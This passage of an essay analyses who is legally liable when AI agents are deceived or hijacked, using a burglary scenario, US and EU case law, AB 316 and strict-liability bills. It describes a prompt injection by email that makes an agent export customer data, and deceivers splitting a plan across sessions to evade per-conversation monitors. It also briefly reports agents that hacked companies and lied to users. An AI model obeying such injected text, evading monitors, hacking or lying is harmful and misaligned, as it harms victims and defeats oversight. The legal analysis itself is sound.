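| What it can prevent only at great cost | A plan whose other steps run through other companies | A lie about one particular house |

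Suppose a burglar hires a removals firm and lies to its AI agent to get a locksmith booked. The firm has the contract, which lists a different address from the booking, and could have its software compare the two before every locksmith booking. The developer sees this booking among millions of requests, and sees the contract only if the agent opens it. The developer can train the model to compare addresses before an action that is hard to undo, which would help all its customers a little, but this burglary would be much easier for the firm to prevent.

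Now suppose the removals firm is a front, and its owners set up the assistant to learn when customers' homes will be empty. The deployer is then the deceiver, so the developer is the only company left that can stop the plan. The developer can see that the assistant asks every customer about valuables and holiday dates, which no single customer can see. But the decisive evidence may be outside the conversations, as it was with the dating apps, whose advertising promised human company. To look for it, the developer would have to investigate its deployers, most of which are honest and have confidential business.

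In the third variant, an outsider emails the firm's assistant a hidden instruction to send him the list of moving dates. The firm and its customers are both victims. But the firm chose to let an agent that reads strangers' emails also export the customer list, and it could have withheld that permission with almost no inconvenience. The developer also had precautions to take, because it is better placed than any deployer to make the model less likely to obey such instructions. If the outsider had used an employee's account instead, as may have happened at Binance, the instruction would have seemed to come from a legitimate user, and most of the useful precautions would have been the firm's to take.

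### Carelessness when someone else commits the crime

A victim suing a company for negligence has to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure harmed her. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* sets out the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person.

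Courts in common-law countries don't usually require anyone to protect strangers from criminals, but they make exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A developer whose reviewers have read a user's violent plans may know as much as the therapist did, but its relationship with the user is much looser, and a court would have to decide whether that relationship was close enough to create a similar duty.

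Courts are also more willing to find a duty when the defendant created the danger. The removals firm's agent sent a locksmith to the householder's door, so she can argue that the firm helped create the danger and didn't just fail to rescue her from it. That argument would be harder to make against a website where burglars talk to each other.

The next question is how much care was reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution, $c$, with the loss, $L$, multiplied by the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability, $\Delta p$. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

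$$c < \Delta p \times L.$$

Suppose one locksmith booking in 1,000 is for a burglary that does $10,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10 a booking. The firm could phone the letting agent about every booking, or only when the address differs from the one on the contract, as it does for 5% of families and half of burglars. Each call costs $5. As before, 10% of families and 95% of burglars fail the check, and a family that fails has to wait a day, at a cost of $200.

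| Precaution | Cost per booking | Loss prevented per booking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phone about every booking | $25.00 | $9.50 |
| Phone only if the addresses differ | $1.25 | $4.75 |

With these invented numbers, the firm is careless if it never compares the addresses, but it doesn't have to phone about everybody. Courts rarely have figures like these, and a jury that already knows the burglary happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

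The firm will also say that the burglar caused the loss. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm, but usually not if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the act careless. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and took the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because the purpose of locking a door is to keep thieves out. Comparing addresses before sending a locksmith serves a similar purpose.

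This duty covers only foreseeable harm. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema, damaging neighbouring buildings. The owners weren't liable because nobody had told them about earlier break-ins or fires and they had no particular reason to expect a fire. After GTG-1002 and the cases that followed, an AI company can hardly make the same argument about a hacker who poses as a security tester, though it might once have done so.

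The victim must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. A burglar can phone a locksmith himself, so the firm could argue that she would have lost her jewellery anyway. That argument is harder to make when spies needed an agent to work through a network for hours, unless another company's agent would have done the same. The proof by Sun and colleagues may also help a developer. If no monitor could have distinguished the deceiver's requests from honest ones, the developer wasn't careless for failing to build one, although a court could still ask whether it should have checked identities.

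### When a company becomes an accomplice

Aiding and abetting is a more serious accusation than carelessness because it makes the company a participant in the wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed by an ISIS member in a Turkish nightclub sued social media companies under a federal terrorism statute, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the companies. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS used their platforms and did too little about it, but they gave ISIS no special treatment.

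The Court contrasts this with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 half-strength tablets a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though federal officials had warned it that doctors like him were using it as a source.

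A deceived company falls well outside this doctrine, because it didn't know about the crime and so can't have consciously joined in. The doctrine becomes relevant when the company learns of a possible crime, for example because its monitor flags an account or a victim complains, and keeps serving the customer.

Three later rulings make even that hard to turn into liability. In 2025 the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion. The Court reasoned that failing to act rarely counts as aiding, and that a merchant who knows some customers will misuse his goods isn't their accomplice. Mexico's complaint also gave no reason to think that the makers, who sold to distributors, paid attention to the individual dealers those distributors supplied.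 An AI developer would find that last argument harder to use. Even when a deployer stands between it and the user, a developer that hosts the model processes every request itself and may have a monitor's score for each one.

The second ruling concerned warnings about particular customers. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers whose accounts had repeatedly been reported for illegal downloads, and a jury awarded the music industry $1 billion. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged it or tailored the service to it. The ruling covers only copyright, but it shows that the current Court is willing to infer little from knowledge alone.

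In June 2026, practitioners of the Falun Gong religion lost a case over surveillance technology that Cisco had allegedly developed for the Chinese government. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Court held that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't let victims sue anyone for aiding torture, because it doesn't mention aiding and abetting. The Court also ruled out new claims under an older statute on violations of international law. Victims can therefore bring a federal claim of this kind only if a statute provides for it.

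A developer would still risk liability if it behaved like the pharmacy, say by offering discounts and engineering support to an account it had good reason to think was breaking into banks. Otherwise, victims are more likely to succeed by suing for negligence. Mexico couldn't rely on negligence because a federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits, but that statute doesn't cover software companies. A different federal law, Section 230, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The Court had planned to rule on its reach in a companion case to *Taamneh* but avoided the question, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes. Section 230 would be hard to apply to an agent in any case, since the agent writes its own messages and makes its own bookings.

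### AB 316 and the states' suits against OpenAI

Since California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some AI developers had tried to use that defence.

The removals firm therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody told the agent to send the locksmith. Neither can the developer, nor the burglar, who also used the agent. But the statute leaves every other defence open, so the firm can still produce evidence that the burglary was unforeseeable, that its own conduct made no difference, or that the burglar deserves most of the blame. AB 316 creates no new duty, so it doesn't help a householder who can't prove carelessness.

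Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of creating models that hacked into other companies and lied to users (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states argue that these risks were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has found nothing else close to the July incident, in which one of its agents hacked another AI company.

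The states are using consumer protection law, which lets them focus on what OpenAI told its customers. Unlike a victim's family suing for negligence, they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular shooting. The suits may settle little about deceived agents, because a company can describe its safeguards honestly and still have an agent that a burglar can deceive.

### The European rules

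The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, an introductory passage makes clear that this includes AI systems. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a removals firm that offers an agent under its own brand could be liable even if it rents the model from someone else. The model's developer can also be liable if the model was the defective component.

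A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. An agent that follows any instruction a stranger emails it would probably fail this test. It is harder to call an agent defective for acting on a lie that would also have convinced a careful clerk.

If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, though, the Directive makes the company compensate the victim in full, even if that act was a crime. The company can then try to recover the money from the third party. In a Californian negligence case, by contrast, the company can argue that the burglar was partly at fault.

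The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a victim shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent would surely include the trace. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can make a similar presumption if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Research on decomposition attacks will make this defense harder to prove each year.

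However, many victims of deceived agents fall outside the Directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not companies' losses. It also excludes purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The organisations that GTG-1002 spied on could claim nothing under it. The burgled householder might also struggle, because a thief takes property without damaging or destroying it. She would have a better claim if the burglar injured her, or if a hijacked agent had wiped her family photographs.

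Each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The EU's AI Act instead relies on regulators and fines. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties already apply, and the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

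Deployers' main duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. These deployers must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028. An assistant that books vans and locksmiths probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to the removals firm even after those dates.

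### What a contract can shift

Developers also impose duties on their customers by contract. For example, their access programmes for security work have rules on resale, staff use and permission to test.

A deceiver will agree to any terms, so they do little to stop him directly, though they give the developer grounds to close his account. The terms have more effect on honest deployers, partly because they can become evidence. A firm that promised to check permissions and never did will find it hard to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen the problem. A developer that writes a strict policy and never looks for violations may face the same difficulty.

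Contracts can also determine who pays for losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complains that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to deployers who can do little to test the models.

But the householder never signed a contract, so an agreement between the developer and the removals firm can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away her claim against either. The Product Liability Directive goes further by barring companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under the Directive, even their own customer.

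### Who should pay

Politicians in Europe and America are arguing about whether to add to these rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, said the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved. A bipartisan group of US senators wants makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

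#### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a worse one. When a customer lies to the agent, that party would usually be the deployer. When the deployer is a front, it would usually be the developer. When the agent is hijacked, it would depend on whether the main problem was an unnecessary permission or a model that was too easy to deceive.

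Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor who thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy models when their choices contribute. Developers can spread the cost of one improvement over millions of users. But I expect the division of responsibility to vary more than that suggests, because improving a model won't give it the facts of a particular case, such as who lives in a house.

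Calabresi's rule is hard to apply because somebody has to work out who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and the companies may not know until a court decides. Preventing many harms also takes precautions from both the deployer and the developer. If the deployer bears the whole cost, the developer has less reason to fix a weakness that affects everyone.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting, where debris may land in the wrong place despite every precaution. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category.

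The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months, so a series of smaller harms could qualify. The bill would cover only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It would exempt deployers and cancel any contract that makes them reimburse the developer. Deployers would remain liable under other laws.

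The case for holding developers strictly liable is strongest when the deceiver has vanished or has no money. The victims would otherwise get nothing, while the developer profits from the service and can buy insurance. Victims also wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a model. And a developer that pays for every catastrophe has a reason to invest in precautions that no court would have thought to require.

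The argument against it is that a developer would have to pay for harm caused by lies it had no way of detecting. The developer might respond by demanding a passport from everyone, refusing more honest requests or withdrawing from whole fields such as biology. The comparison with blasting is also imperfect, because debris from a blast can cause harm without a criminal directing it. Under the bill, victims needn't prove an absence of human control, which suggests that it covers misuse, but it doesn't specify whether a deceiver's crime would break the chain of causation. Developers would surely argue that the crime does.

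The bill also does little to address most of the recorded cases, because a burglary, a bulk-mail scheme or a fake dating service would by itself fall far below its thresholds. For harms of that size, negligence seems the better rule, because it gives the removals firm a reason to compare the addresses without making it liable for a lie that nobody could have caught. Ryan Calo, another law professor, tells Axios that negligence is harder for victims to prove but can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

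#### Protection for meeting a standard

A legislature could instead protect companies that meet a set standard of care. For example, the removals firm might be safe from lawsuits if it gave its agent only the permissions it needed, checked its records before irreversible steps and kept the agent's traces for a year. A small firm would then know what to do, which is hard to work out from a general duty to be reasonable.

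California already requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). A legislature could make protection from liability depend on following such a framework. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the two companies were backing opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes.

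A fixed standard can go out of date quickly, and deceivers can read it too. If the law protected any company that monitored each conversation separately, deceivers would open a new session for every step, and the company would have no legal reason to link the sessions. A company that helped write the standard might also choose one it already met.

An offer of legal protection motivates companies only if they would otherwise risk being held liable. Since 1998, internet providers have been able to earn protection from copyright lawsuits by, among other things, cutting off repeat infringers. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had left providers with no realistic risk of liability, and so with little reason to keep cutting anyone off. Similarly, if courts rarely hold AI companies liable for their users' crimes, few companies will go to much trouble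 to earn an exemption.

A weaker version would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care without making it conclusive. The removals firm would normally win if it had met the standard, but the householder could still show that the firm had ignored an obvious contradiction. This would keep most of the certainty and give companies a reason to act on what they learn after the standard is written.

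### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets anyone run the model on their own computers and loses most of what the table credits to developers. Its useful decisions come earlier, when it trains and tests the model and chooses whether to release it. In a negligence case, a court would mainly examine those decisions. Users routinely retrain such models to remove their refusals, so the developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

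Much of the responsibility moves to the deployer when it runs a downloaded model on its own server. If the removals firm does this, it is the only company that can monitor the agent, and it may have to provide safeguards that a hosted service would have included.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a hobbyist's model. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may still be covered by the directive. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, so a firm that retrains an open model and sells it could be liable for what it changed.

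The proposals for strict liability differ on who should be liable. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that releases a model's weights would remain liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a version derived from it. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* instead proposes holding whoever deploys a model liable, so that companies couldn't avoid responsibility by using an open model.

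Holding only deployers liable would reward developers for publishing dangerous models and leaving the risk to others, and the deployer may be a criminal whom nobody can find. Holding developers liable for five years could end the release of the most capable open models, including to researchers and small firms that use them honestly. It would also be hard to enforce against developers in other countries, and many of the best open models come from China.
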